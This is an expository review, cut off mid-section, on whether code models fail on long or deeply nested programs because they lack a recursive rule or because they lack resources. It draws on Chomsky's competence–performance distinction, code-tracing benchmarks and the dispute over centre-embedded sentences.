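# When Code Models Fail on Deep Nesting and Long Programs: Missing Rule or Limited Resources?

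## What do competence and performance mean for a model that reads code?

A code model is a language model that people use to write, complete or trace computer programs, where tracing means working out step by step what a program does when it runs. Code models tend to do well on short programs with little nesting, and worse on programs that are long or that put many constructs inside one another. There are at least two possible reasons for this. The model may have learned a method that only works for small cases, or it may have learned a general rule but lack the resources to apply it to larger ones. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

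The terms come from linguists, who first met this problem in people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on actual occasions. Competence is a system of rules, some of which are recursive, meaning they apply to their own results, so a finite set of them covers sentences of any depth. English grammar, for example, sets no limit on how many clauses a speaker can nest inside one another. Performance also reflects memory, distraction and slips.

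Chomsky's example was a sentence about "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The students recognized the boy, and the boy pointed out the man. Most people struggle to follow this, but have no trouble with one clause fewer ("the man who the boy pointed out"). Chomsky gave no measured figure for where people give up, so "one or two levels" is a rough description. He claimed that the hard sentence is as grammatical as the easy one, because the same rules give it a meaning in the same way, and that finite memory explains the difficulty.

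The difficulty comes from having to remember an unfinished clause while starting and finishing another, rather than from the number of clauses. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has two relative clauses, but it is easy to understand because the listener never has to do this.

### More resources, no new learning

Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, had already derived something close to a test from this. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly may still fail at long sums in their head. Suppose one device stores those rules and has a small working space, and an engineer builds a second to handle only the sums the first can manage in that space. Both get the same sums right. With pencil and paper, the first improves "without additional instruction", but the second needs a redesign before it can do any other sums.

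Chomsky had found a mechanical procedure that takes a grammar (from a broad class) and a number *m*, and produces a finite device that analyses the grammar's sentences if their degree of self-embedding is at most *m*. The degree of self-embedding is roughly how many times a phrase sits inside another phrase of the same type, with material on both sides of it. A larger *m* gives a device that analyses deeper sentences using the same grammar, and for any given sentence, some *m* is large enough.

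A short program shows the same thing with less machinery. This is a function in the programming language Python:

```python
def count(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
    return 1 + count(n - 1)
```

To count to *n*, the function counts to *n* − 1 and adds one. So `count(3)` has to wait for `count(2)`, which waits for `count(1)`, which waits for `count(0)`. Python keeps the waiting calls on a stack, a list of records from which it only ever removes the most recent one. Each record holds one call's values and the place where that call paused. Python also limits the number of records on the stack. The limit is typically 1,000 according to the tutorial *sys.setrecursionlimit()*, where a very similar function reaches it and stops with an error. So `count(5000)` fails, but after `sys.setrecursionlimit(10000)` raises the limit, the same three lines of code return 5000.

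Consider a table that lists the right answer for exactly those numbers on which `count` succeeds under the default ceiling. If we score only right and wrong answers, the table and `count` get the same score. When someone raises the ceiling, `count` reaches 5,000, but the table still fails on the same numbers as before. The table can improve only if it gains new rows, which would be new learning.

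That gives a working test: a system has the recursive rule if it would succeed with more resources and no new learning.

The test needs some care even in Python. The Python documentation's *sys* page explains that the recursion limit keeps runaway recursion from overflowing a second limit, the machine's own stack, and that setting it too high can lead to a crash. *PEP 651* (Mark Shannon, 2021) proposed handling the two limits separately, so that programs could safely set a recursion limit of a million, but Python's Steering Council turned it down. Someone who relieves the wrong limit will see no improvement and may mistakenly conclude that the rule is missing. Python reports a `RecursionError` when a program hits the recursion limit, but a language model that runs short of a resource usually just produces a wrong answer, as fluent as a right one.

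Chomsky's book also raises a harder case. Clauses inside clauses of the same type seem to be worse than other kinds of nesting, and a shortage of memory alone does not explain why. Chomsky guessed that people may find it difficult to start a procedure for analysing a phrase when they are already in the middle of that same procedure. A version of Python with this defect would hold all three lines of `count` and fail at `count(1)`, however much memory it had. Under the working test, this counts as a missing rule, though that seems not quite right when all three lines are present.

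Success can also mislead. Miller and Chomsky consider strings made of some *a*'s, one *c* and some *b*'s, with a grammar that builds them by embedding. A device that follows this grammar but has room for only one level of self-embedding cannot analyse *aacbb*, which has two. A much cruder device that only checks the order of the letters will accept strings of any length. It uses a shortcut (a simpler rule that happens to agree with the intended one on the cases at hand), and the shortcut still works on strings too deep for the first device. So a model's success on deep inputs is evidence for a recursive rule only if no shortcut would have passed.

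### What a language model can run short of

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both the prompt and its output so far. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that virtually all modern language models are transformers. The most common variety learns by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it.

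A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a fixed series of layers revises one after another. Within each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other tokens. To update a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. The weights add up to one, so in a longer program the same total is divided among more tokens.

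A transformer has no separate stack. To trace `count(5000)`, it has to keep track of its place among the open calls in those lists of numbers, or write the calls out as tokens and read them back, which is called a chain of thought or scratchpad. Both methods are limited by the precision of attention, the number of layers, the number of tokens the model may output, and the size of the window. An experimenter can relax some of these limits without any training, for instance by allowing a longer answer. The designers fix the number of layers before training, so it is less clear what relaxing that limit would mean.

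### Four measures of size

Programs can be large in different ways, and which resource a model runs out of depends on the way. Miller and Chomsky drew a similar distinction for sentences when they pointed out that the linguist Victor Yngve's depth measure, which counts the symbols a speaker has postponed, is quite distinct from the degree of embedding. For code, four measures of size matter.

Program length is the number of lines or tokens in the program's text. Nesting depth is how many constructs enclose the innermost one in that text. Recursion depth is how many calls are open at once when the program runs, and trace length is how many steps or tokens it takes to write out the whole run. Program length and nesting depth depend only on the text, while recursion depth and trace length depend on the run and can change when a single input changes.

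The textbook function for Fibonacci numbers pulls all four apart:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2: return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The text has three lines. Its nesting depth is 2, counting statements only, since a `def` and an `if` enclose the first `return`. Running `fib(20)` never has more than 20 calls open at once. Yet the function calls itself over and over on the same small numbers, 21,891 calls in all, and Python executes 32,836 lines before it has an answer. (Python's `settrace` facility, which reports each call, line and return as it happens, lets anyone check such counts.) Other programs come out differently:

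| Program | Lines of text | Nesting depth | Recursion depth | Lines executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fib(20)` | 3 | 2 | 20 | 32,836 |
| `count(900)` | 3 | 2 | 901 | 1,801 |
| Ten true `if` statements, each inside the last, around one assignment | 11 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 1,000 assignments in a row | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model traces `fib(5)` correctly and fails on `fib(20)`. The cause could be trace length rather than recursion depth. Only 20 calls are open at once, but a trace of more than thirty thousand lines could exhaust the output allowance of a model that can handle the depth. Going from `count(5)` to `count(900)` increases both depth and trace length, so either could cause a failure there. An experiment about depth has to hold length steady, or at least vary the two separately.

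### Carrying the distinction over to machines

Chomsky was writing about people, and it takes an argument to apply the distinction to a neural network. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, made one by pointing to fields that compare very different minds for a living. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea about gravity. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tried a test that needs no hands, a puppet show in which some objects rest on a surface and others float. Infants stare longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone's point is that researchers who see a machine fail in some bizarre way owe it the same second look. (Some failures survive any second look. An English speaker who does not follow Mandarin has no hidden Mandarin waiting for better conditions.)

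One of Firestone's cases concerns image classifiers that label a pattern of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle". People don't describe the pattern that way, but they can use any words they like, while the classifier has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance. This shows that some of the apparent difference came from limiting the classifier to fixed labels, though the result is modest and doesn't show that people and classifiers see alike.

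Another case is a less convincing example of hidden competence. Many image classifiers label a cat with elephant-skin texture an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained such networks on pictures whose texture did not indicate the object, and the networks began to classify by shape. Firestone takes this to mean that they could already have used shape but their environment had never required it. By Miller and Chomsky's standard, though, retraining is instruction, so the experiment shows that the networks could learn to use shape, not that they already had the rule.

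Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the argument to language models and define the terms without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that researchers mostly use the distinction to explain away a model's successes and seldom ask whether its failures might be equally superficial. They name three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide a capacity.

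A model can perform badly because the task makes an extra demand. Hu and Frank tested in two ways whether models track agreement between subject and verb. They asked the model which of two sentences was better English, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because the model does not also have to judge grammar in words. Millière and Rathkopf call such a demand auxiliary when it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity under test.

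Another is a bottleneck in the computation available when the model runs. The evidence here fits the working test well, because the weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same throughout. Muennighoff and colleagues let a model write more reasoning before answering, and it did better on hard mathematics and science problems. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can pass its internal state through the same block of layers any number of times without generating any text. Given a sentence about needing larger jars for a lamp project because the blank "were too big", it favoured "jars" after a few passes and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. This is about the closest anyone has come to adding layers with no new learning, but they designed the model for it, and an ordinary transformer has no setting for repeating layers.

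The remaining factor, which they call mechanistic interference, has no obvious counterpart in Miller and Chomsky. Nanda and colleagues followed a small transformer as it learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network formed a circuit (connected parts that carry out a computation together) that solves the problem in general, but it also kept memorized answers to particular sums. Until later training removed them, these memorized answers caused errors on new sums, even though the network already had the rule and was not short of any resource.

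### Can any failure be excused?

The distinction between competence and performance may make competence unfalsifiable. When a model fails, its defender can blame memory, then the prompt if more memory does not help, and then some interfering circuit. The phrase "ideal conditions" is loose enough to allow this, and the tradition behind it has not always welcomed tests. Chomsky thought it unlikely that anyone would find a necessary and sufficient operational criterion for whether a sentence is grammatical.

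Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over whether a failure by language models showed a lack of competence or only a limit on performance. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat average human performance at letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked any general ability. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. This reply defends the models only if counting is a side demand of the task rather than part of reasoning by analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet.

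Code raises the same question more sharply. When a model traces a recursive function, is keeping track of the open calls a side demand or most of the task? In Python the two are clearly separate, since the function's three lines contain the rule and the interpreter keeps the stack. A model has to follow the rule and keep the stack itself. Before arguing about whether a model has a capacity, it is probably most defensible to say whether that capacity is stating the rule, applying it for one step, or carrying it through a whole run.

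A claim that a model has hidden competence can be tested if whoever makes it names in advance the limit that is causing the failures and a change that would relieve that limit without retraining the model or giving it the rule. If the change makes no difference, the claim fails for that limit. Giving the same help to something known to lack the rule provides a control. Raising the recursion limit rescues `count` but not the lookup table, so the rescue is evidence that `count` has the rule. Help that rescued both would not show whether either had it. Worked examples in the prompt are the main kind of help that is hard to classify, because they can either orient a model to a task or teach it the task. This ambiguity recurs in the experiments on nested English sentences.

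Such appeals can fail. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees have a capacity for language and lack only the vocal anatomy for speech, so they raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone gives a parallel from machine vision. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor visual acuity did not cause the failure, and the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did. Firestone concedes that someone could still propose another obstacle for Nim or the networks, but there are fewer left to propose.

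Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model as the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor is affecting its performance. They warn that researchers can decode a circuit that contributes little to what the network does, so finding a rule inside a model does not show that the model uses it.

### Four readings of a failure

A code model's error on a long or deeply nested program has four possible interpretations, each with a counterpart in the counting example.

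The model may have no general rule, only memorized cases or a shortcut that, like the lookup table, fails beyond a certain size. In that case, it would still fail in the same places if given extra room.

A model may have the rule but lack the resources to apply it, like `count` under the default ceiling. If so, relaxing the right limit should restore accuracy without training.

Other parts of the network may outweigh the rule. For example, a program might contain both `count` and a faulty table, and use the table whenever it finds an entry there. More memory would not help this program, but deleting the table would, without changing `count`. The working test therefore has to include removing an obstacle as well as adding a resource.

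The test may also be at fault. The marking script may accept only "5,000" when the function returns 5000, the answer key may be wrong, or the question may also require a skill unrelated to recursion.

A single model can fit more than one of these descriptions. It might apply a true rule to function calls and a shortcut to brackets. Or it might have a sound rule that fails at one depth because applying it exceeds the model's capacity, and at another because a memorized pattern overrides it.

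## What happens to code models as programs grow longer and more deeply nested?

Neural networks had trouble with nested programs before transformers existed. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network to read a short Python program one character at a time and then write the number the program prints. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads its input once and must fit what it needs into a fixed-size memory. They therefore used only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass with constant memory. These programs could include addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignments, `if` expressions that choose between values, and `for` loops, but not nested loops or recursive functions.

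Two settings controlled the difficulty. "Length" set the number of digits in the program's numbers, not the length of its text. "Nesting" set the number of operations the generator could combine. In each round, the generator picked an operation at random and filled each of its slots with either a new random number or a piece of code from an earlier round. With four-digit numbers and nesting set to 3, it produced programs such as `print(((1090-3305)+9466))`.

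Accuracy fell as either setting rose. The scores count correct characters rather than correct answers, and Zaremba and Sutskever used teacher forcing, giving the network the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one. Entirely correct answers seem to have been much rarer. They published nine sample programs for four digits and nesting 3. The network trained with their best method got two fully right, and both answers already appeared in the program text. One of the two programs was `print((7135 if 6710>((d+7080)*14) else 7200))`, which prints 7200.

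Zaremba and Sutskever noted that a network could get many digits right by adding column by column and ignoring the carries, and said they did not know how far their own network had progressed beyond such tricks. Finding out would have required test programs unlike the training programs, but both sets were generated with the same settings. The experiment therefore shows that deeper programs were harder to learn, but it does not test length generalization (success on inputs longer than any in training) or depth generalization (the same for nesting or recursion depth). It also can't separate the effect of depth from that of additional arithmetic, because a higher nesting setting allowed more operations.

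Networks trained on easy programs first and hard ones later sometimes did worse than networks trained only on hard ones, and the best method mixed difficulties throughout training. Zaremba and Sutskever guessed that a network uses its whole memory for small problems and then has to reorganize it when bigger ones arrive. If so, how much memory a network could use depended partly on its training, not only on its number of cells.

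### Nesting in an invented language

Modern models have read a great deal of Python, so a correct answer about Python may come partly from memory. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) invented small programming languages and put the grammar in the prompt. The programs move a robot around a grid, using loops and `if` statements that can be nested inside one another. Most of the experiments replaced keywords such as `loop` with meaningless strings such as `v_takv`. In the hardest task, the model had to turn instructions in templated English into a program with exactly the same structure.

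The generator capped nesting depth at 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20. With a cap of 2, 42% of the programs that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash wrote followed the grammar, and 39% had the right structure. These figures fell to 21.5% and 9% with a cap of 10, and to 10% and 0.5% with a cap of 20. The model wrote out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before each of these answers. Without it, the model got almost no structures right even with a cap of 5.

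The test covered ten models on 200 programs at a cap of 10. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the right structure most often, in 39.5% of cases, against 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 6% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. But 60.5% of GPT-5-mini's programs left the robot in the right place with the right objects, compared with 16% of GPT-5.2's. If a model simplifies (4 × 0) + 4 to 4, its program still works but fails on structure. The structural score therefore counts harmless simplifications as failures along with lost nesting, so the behaviour score is probably a fairer guide to whether a model followed the instructions.

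It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from depth. More than half of MiMo-V2-Flash's programs broke the grammar even at a depth cap of 2, where there is hardly any nesting. The generator also limits depth but not size. Each block holds a random number of statements, any of which may open another block, so a higher cap allows much larger programs.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that more code lowers scores even at the same maximum depth. They kept that depth at 10 and changed only how often an `if` had an else-branch. 22.5% of MiMo-V2-Flash's programs worked when no `if` had one, compared with 11.5% when every `if` did. More complicated arithmetic and conditions also lowered the share of correct structures, from 10.5% to 4%. Using ordinary keywords raised that share only from 9% to 10.5%, a difference of three programs out of 200. This is weak support for the paper's claim that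 models rely heavily on familiar words.

### Predicting what a short function returns

Most of the evidence on ordinary Python comes from a simpler task, in which a model reads a function and an input and predicts the output. *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning* (Liu and Jabbarvand, 2025) introduces ExeRScope, a program that sorts results on this task by properties of the code. Liu and Jabbarvand applied it to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 1,450 programs from four existing benchmarks. The models struggled with nested `if` statements and nested loops. Accuracy also tended to be lower when loops ran more times and when the code had more independent paths, and both correlations were moderate to strong.

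The decline was not steady, and Liu and Jabbarvand took this as a sign that other factors were involved. They call `for` and `while` loops "recursions", which can mislead. Their breakdown by type of construct covers loops and conditions, not functions that call themselves.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) similarly analyzes CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, by how many branching decisions a run passes through. Accuracy dropped markedly as the number of decisions rose to three, then recovered somewhat between about five and fifteen. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newer models, accuracy did not fall as decisions increased.

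Much of this decline had disappeared by early 2025 in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100 list-processing programs from a small language of their own and translated them into Python. The programs were 4 to 24 lines long, with equal numbers in each size band. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, from 2023, predicted 46% of outputs correctly, and its accuracy fell quickly as programs got longer. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, both from January 2025, predicted about 98% and 99% correctly and were highly accurate at every size.

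Errors return when programs get harder. *ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) tested whether models could predict the outputs of code that the same models had written and that had passed every test. A model succeeded on a program only if it predicted every test output correctly. OpenAI's o1, on its high-effort setting, succeeded on 97.4% of short problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and on 64% of competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The competition problems had about 15 tests each, compared with 7 for HumanEval. But if o1 had kept the same accuracy per test, and errors on different tests were independent, the extra tests would have lowered its success rate only to about 95%. Most of the drop must come from the programs or their inputs, though the comparison doesn't show which property of them is responsible.

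### Writing out the whole run

Predicting an output leaves the steps in between unchecked. Beger and Dutta (2025), in *CoCoNUT*, asked models to list, in order, the number of every line that Python executes. They took 1,083 runs of HumanEval solutions and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Accuracy fell steeply with trace length:

| Lines in the trace | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
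|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 93.8% | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| 3–5 | 91.0% | 86.6% | 59.7% |
| 5–10 | 84.8% | 65.0% | 19.2% |
| 10–25 | 56.2% | 26.6% | 1.3% |
| 25–40 | 24.0% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Over 40 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These models answered without writing out their reasoning first. Letting them do so helped on mid-length traces, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26.6% to 41.2% on traces of 10 to 25 lines, but made almost no difference beyond 40 lines. A longer trace also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so some decline would happen even if no step got harder.

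Beger and Dutta also collected 66 recursive programs with five runs each, and no model traced more than 3% of these runs correctly. Length, rather than recursion itself, could account for most of this result. Beger and Dutta note that the recursive programs were generally longer, and so were their traces. When answering directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.9% on the recursive programs, but it also scored only 2% on HumanEval traces over 40 lines, as the table shows.

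Their analysis of individual errors supports the same conclusion. They checked five of Gemini's traces for each advanced topic, including recursion, and recorded the first mistake in each. Most of these mistakes were unrelated to the topic. The model had wrongly listed or wrongly skipped a line that defines a function. However, they also report that models lost track of recursion after a certain depth and often fell into endless loops, but they give no figure for that depth.

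How a model stores its progress can greatly affect how many steps of a program it can follow. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, trained a small Llama model to keep updating one record of a program's current state, and the model succeeded on some runs of up to 14,000 steps.

### Lengths that were missing from training

None of these tests of large models shows whether a program was longer than those in training. In *On the Generalizability of Transformer Models to Code Completions of Different Lengths*, Cooper, Tufano and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of the training programs by training 32 small transformers to fill in missing code. They sorted Java and Python functions into short, medium and long groups, and trained each model on one group or on a mixture. Every blank was 11 tokens long and every training set had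 280,000 examples, so neither answer length nor the number of examples could explain a difference in results.

They compared four ways of giving a transformer information about the position of each token. The best of them, which comes from a model called T5, produced these shares of exactly correct completions in Java:

| Training functions | Tested on short (6–96 tokens) | Tested on medium (97–180) | Tested on long (181–1,024) |
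|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18.4% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Long | 1.4% | 11.3% | 17.0% |

The bottom left figure is surprising because a model trained only on long functions did far worse on short ones than on long ones. Limited resources can't explain this, since the short functions needed fewer resources than the long ones. The mismatch between training and test data hurt performance in both directions. Some of that mismatch may be in content rather than length, since a 50-token function probably does different things from a 500-token one. Still, the result is a reason not to read every failure on longer code as a sign of limited resources.

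### Chained programs and deep call stacks

Another way to make a task bigger is to join existing tasks. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) chained two or three programs with compatible input and output types, so that each program's output became the next one's input. DeepSeek-R1 predicted the output of single CRUXEval functions 94% of the time, but only 79% of the time for chains of either two or three. On SAFIM, where the model fills in a missing block of code, its accuracy fell from 69% for single programs to 17% for chains of two and 16% for chains of three. Chaining did not reduce its accuracy when it translated Python into C (82%, 86% and 85%).

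In two of these three tasks, nearly all the loss came with the second program, and the third program added very little. If size itself were the problem, one would expect the decline to continue. The chains also don't test recursion depth, although `f2(f1(x))` looks nested. Python finishes `f1` before it starts `f2`, so the two calls are never active at the same time. Fang and colleagues inspected failures on the longer SAFIM tasks and found that the model sometimes passed the wrong value from one function to the next. In other cases it repeated itself until it reached its output limit.

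Real software keeps many calls open at once. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-FLUX, a benchmark of 480 questions about what happens when particular tests run in 12 large Python projects. Models could search and read a project's files but could not run anything. GPT-5.4, the best of the five models, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly. It got 69.6% right when the question was about the execution path inside one function, and 25.6% when the path crossed several functions.

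The paths across functions came from runs with deeper call stacks, so it is tempting to blame depth. But the same runs were also about six times as long. Other kinds of question make the pattern less tidy still:

| What the question asks about | Median stack depth | Median lines executed | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path within one function | 7 | 987 | 69.6% |
| Path across functions | 13 | 5,953 | 25.6% |
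| Values of variables | 8 | 3,094 | 48.1% |
| Which assignment each value came from | 6 | 1,030 | 6.8% |
| Properties that hold across many tests | 7 | 9,042 | 81.0% |

GPT-5.4 did worst on questions about where values came from, even though the runs behind those questions were the shallowest in the table and nearly the shortest. It did best on properties that hold across many tests, where the runs were the longest. The type of question evidently matters more here than depth or length, although the medians describe the whole test run and a question may concern only a small part of it. Taherkhani and colleagues also saw cases where a model reconstructed a long run that was explicit in the code but stopped early on a shorter one that went through functions Python calls automatically. A deep call stack in these projects mostly comes from different functions calling one another rather than a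 function calling itself.

### Where newer models begin to fail

There is no single depth or length at which the newer models break down. On short, self-contained functions, the decline has largely disappeared. o3-mini showed almost none up to 24 lines, and Gemini 3 Pro showed none as branching decisions increased. The thresholds of 25 and 40 traced lines are for models from 2024. In the invented robot language, GPT-5.2 failed on most programs at a depth cap of 10, but it was tested only at that cap, so its failures could begin anywhere below it. On whole projects, GPT-5.4 missed about three quarters of the questions on paths across functions, in runs with a median of 13 open calls and about 6,000 executed lines. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

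### What a test of depth has to hold fixed

Deeper programs tend to have longer traces, longer texts and more operations. They are also probably rarer in training data, since programmers generally avoid deep nesting. Any of these differences could lower a model's score.

Rarity alone can greatly reduce accuracy, as Yang and colleagues showed with a second set of programs. They had GPT-4o write 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, and then changed one small thing in each, for example `<` to `<=`. The change altered the output but left the size of the program and the lines it executed about the same. DeepSeek-Coder-33B fell from 92% correct to 37%, and about half the time it gave the output of the original, familiar program. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 80%, while o3-mini stayed at almost 100%. The older models stayed accurate on long functions in their usual form, but got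 worse with length on the altered ones.

To isolate depth, a generator would have to keep the number of tokens, the kinds and number of operations, the size of the numbers, the steps in the run and the length of the answer the same, and change only how the parts fit together. That is possible on a small scale. These three expressions use the same 13 characters, with the numbers in the same order:

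| Expression | Nesting depth | Most numbers kept waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(((8-4)-2)-1)` | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| `((8-4)-(2-1))` | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `(8-(4-(2-1)))` | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Someone reading `(((8-4)-2)-1)` from left to right can keep a single running total. In `(8-(4-(2-1)))`, they must hold the 8 and the 4 until they have done the innermost subtraction. The two expressions are equally deep, so a model that can evaluate only the first has trouble with unfinished operations rather than with depth itself. The sentence about the cat that caught the rat and Chomsky's sentence about the boy and the students differ in the same way. The two arithmetic expressions are not quite equally familiar, because the first gives the same result as `8-4-2-1`, which is how people usually write subtraction.

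None of the studies above changes depth alone. Cooper and colleagues come closest to isolating a single factor, but that factor is length. Zaremba and Sutskever could hold the number of digits fixed while they raised nesting, but the number of operations could rise with it. Li and colleagues held the depth cap fixed and varied other features, so their results show that those features matter but not what depth adds. ExeRScope, CoCoNUT and SWE-FLUX sort or group existing programs, so their deeper programs also differ in whatever usually accompanies depth in real code.

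Cooper and colleagues knew the longest function in each training set because they had built the sets. For a large pretrained model like GPT-5.2, nobody outside the company can look up the deepest nesting in the training text, so a claim that some depth lies "beyond training" is usually an assumption. Inventing keywords doesn't solve this problem, because ten nested loops with strange names still have the same shape as ten nested brackets, and web pages and data files often contain brackets or tags nested that deeply. A model may have seen the shape many times without having to work out what ten nested loops do. The programs that Yang and colleagues randomly sampled are unlikely to have appeared word for word in any training data, but programs of the same depth almost certainly did.

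## Can a failure come from the test and not from the model?

The best-known dispute over whether a test caused a model's failure concerns English and Italian sentences, not code. One group of researchers concluded that transformers fail at recursion where people succeed. Another researcher then gave a language model a short introduction, somewhat like the one the people had received, and the model did better than the people.

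The sentences were centre-embedded, with one clause interrupting another as in Chomsky's example about the boy and the students. Each level adds an interruption:

| Level | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The singer the baker knew left. |
| 2 | The singer the baker the pilot hired knew left. |
| 3 | The singer the baker the pilot the nurse met hired knew left. |

In the last sentence, the nurse met the pilot, the pilot hired the baker, the baker knew the singer, and the singer left. The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, just as Python finishes its most recent waiting call first.

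### The verdict against transformers

The dispute began with an LSTM, the older kind of network that Zaremba and Sutskever used. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied how LSTMs trained on Italian text make a verb agree with a distant subject. In each network, a handful of the 1,300 units handled most of this long-distance agreement. In a sentence like "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the researchers expected "boy" to occupy those units until "knows", leaving no reliable way to keep track of "farmer" until the inner verb, "watches". The network did fail on such inner verbs, and did worse than chance when the two subjects differed in number. Italian students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but stayed above chance.

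Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, then tried English versions on four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave each model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it gave the singular and plural verbs. After "The keys that the man", the models almost always gave "holds" a higher probability than "hold". After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they usually gave "hold" the higher probability, although the verb's subject is still "man". This error occurred when the inner subject ("man") was singular and the other two nouns ("keys" and "cabinets") were plural. They concluded that transformers share the LSTM's weakness in recursive processing.

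There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, both sentences are at level 1 in the table above, since the three extra words lengthen the inner clause without adding another clause. Second, a model with no rule should get about half of these two-way choices right. Scoring well below half means something is pushing the model towards the wrong verb, which could happen even if the model has the rule.

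### Training that only the people received

Each of the students' two sessions began with 40 practice trials, and after every trial the screen showed whether they had answered correctly. The models were given only half a sentence. Lampinen (2024) argued in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that this difference made the comparison unfair. A language model learns to continue all kinds of internet text, including jokes and careless forum posts, so a fragment alone does little to indicate that the continuation should be carefully grammatical.

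Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on the same English sentences, but put two or eight correct sentences in front of each one. A typical two-sentence prompt was "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". The examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test, and none came from the hardest condition. These are Chinchilla's error rates on the inner verb in that condition:

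| Prompt | Test sentence | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 91.8% |
| Two sentences | Standard | 19.2% |
| Eight sentences | Standard | 15.8% |
| Eight sentences | Two more distracting phrases | 19.5% |
| Eight sentences | One level deeper | 38.7% |

With either prompt, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the students. It made fewer errors even on the deeper sentences, which the students never saw, than the students made on the standard ones. A model a tenth of its size also did better than the students.

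Lampinen also reanalyzed the students' answers and found that they missed the hardest kind of violation 53.7% of the time when they first saw it after training, so they may have needed practice too. But only 55 students finished, each saw that violation five times, and the evidence that they improved was marginal. The two tests still differed, because the students read Italian and could report an error up to the end of the sentence, while the model had to choose an English verb immediately. Lampinen's results are therefore better evidence that the original comparison was unfair than that models outperform people.

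Much of Chinchilla's failure without a prompt may have come from a general preference for plural verb forms, unrelated to nesting. It preferred a plural inner verb 25% of the time when all three nouns were singular, but never preferred a singular one when all three were plural. Plural forms such as "hold" are more common in English text because they are also the infinitive and the form used after "I" and "you", as Lakretz and colleagues pointed out when they chose Italian.

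The prompt did more than weaken that preference, because weakening it alone should have raised errors on plural inner verbs. With eight examples, the average error rate across the conditions fell from 6% to 1% on plural inner verbs and from 57% to 9% on singular ones. Results for the outer verb were mixed, as the same prompt raised errors from 4% to 21% in the plural-singular-plural condition but greatly reduced them when the outer subject was singular.

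### Did the prompt reveal the rule or teach it?

Chinchilla might still have learned the rule from the examples in its prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, where examples show a model which familiar task it faces, from task learning, where the model picks up a new mapping from them. One way to test for learning is to replace the answer labels with meaningless symbols, so that the model can't use the labels to recognise the task.

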